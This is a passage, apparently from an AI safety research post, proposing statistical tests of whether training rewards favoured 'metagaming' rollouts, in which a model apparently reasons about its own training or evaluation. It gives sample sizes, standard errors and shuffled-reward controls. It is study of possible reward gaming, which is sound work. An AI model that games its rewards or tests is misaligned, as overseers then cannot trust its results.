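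OpenAI may already have the data to test these explanations. It could start by comparing the average rewards of rollouts with and without metagaming on the same prompt. A run of 10 million rollouts with metagaming in 2% of them would contain 200,000 examples, enough to measure the difference with a standard error of about 0.001. A difference close to zero throughout training would largely rule out the idea that rewards favoured metagaming on those tasks, but it would not rule out transfer from related text.

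A positive gap could still come from the shared cause rather than a real benefit. To tell these apart by resampling, OpenAI would need about 125,000 continuations of each kind to bring the standard error down to 0.002, half of a gap of 0.004. Short runs with shuffled rewards would show how much of the rise happens without selection, and the group sizes would help show which tasks could have produced the gap.
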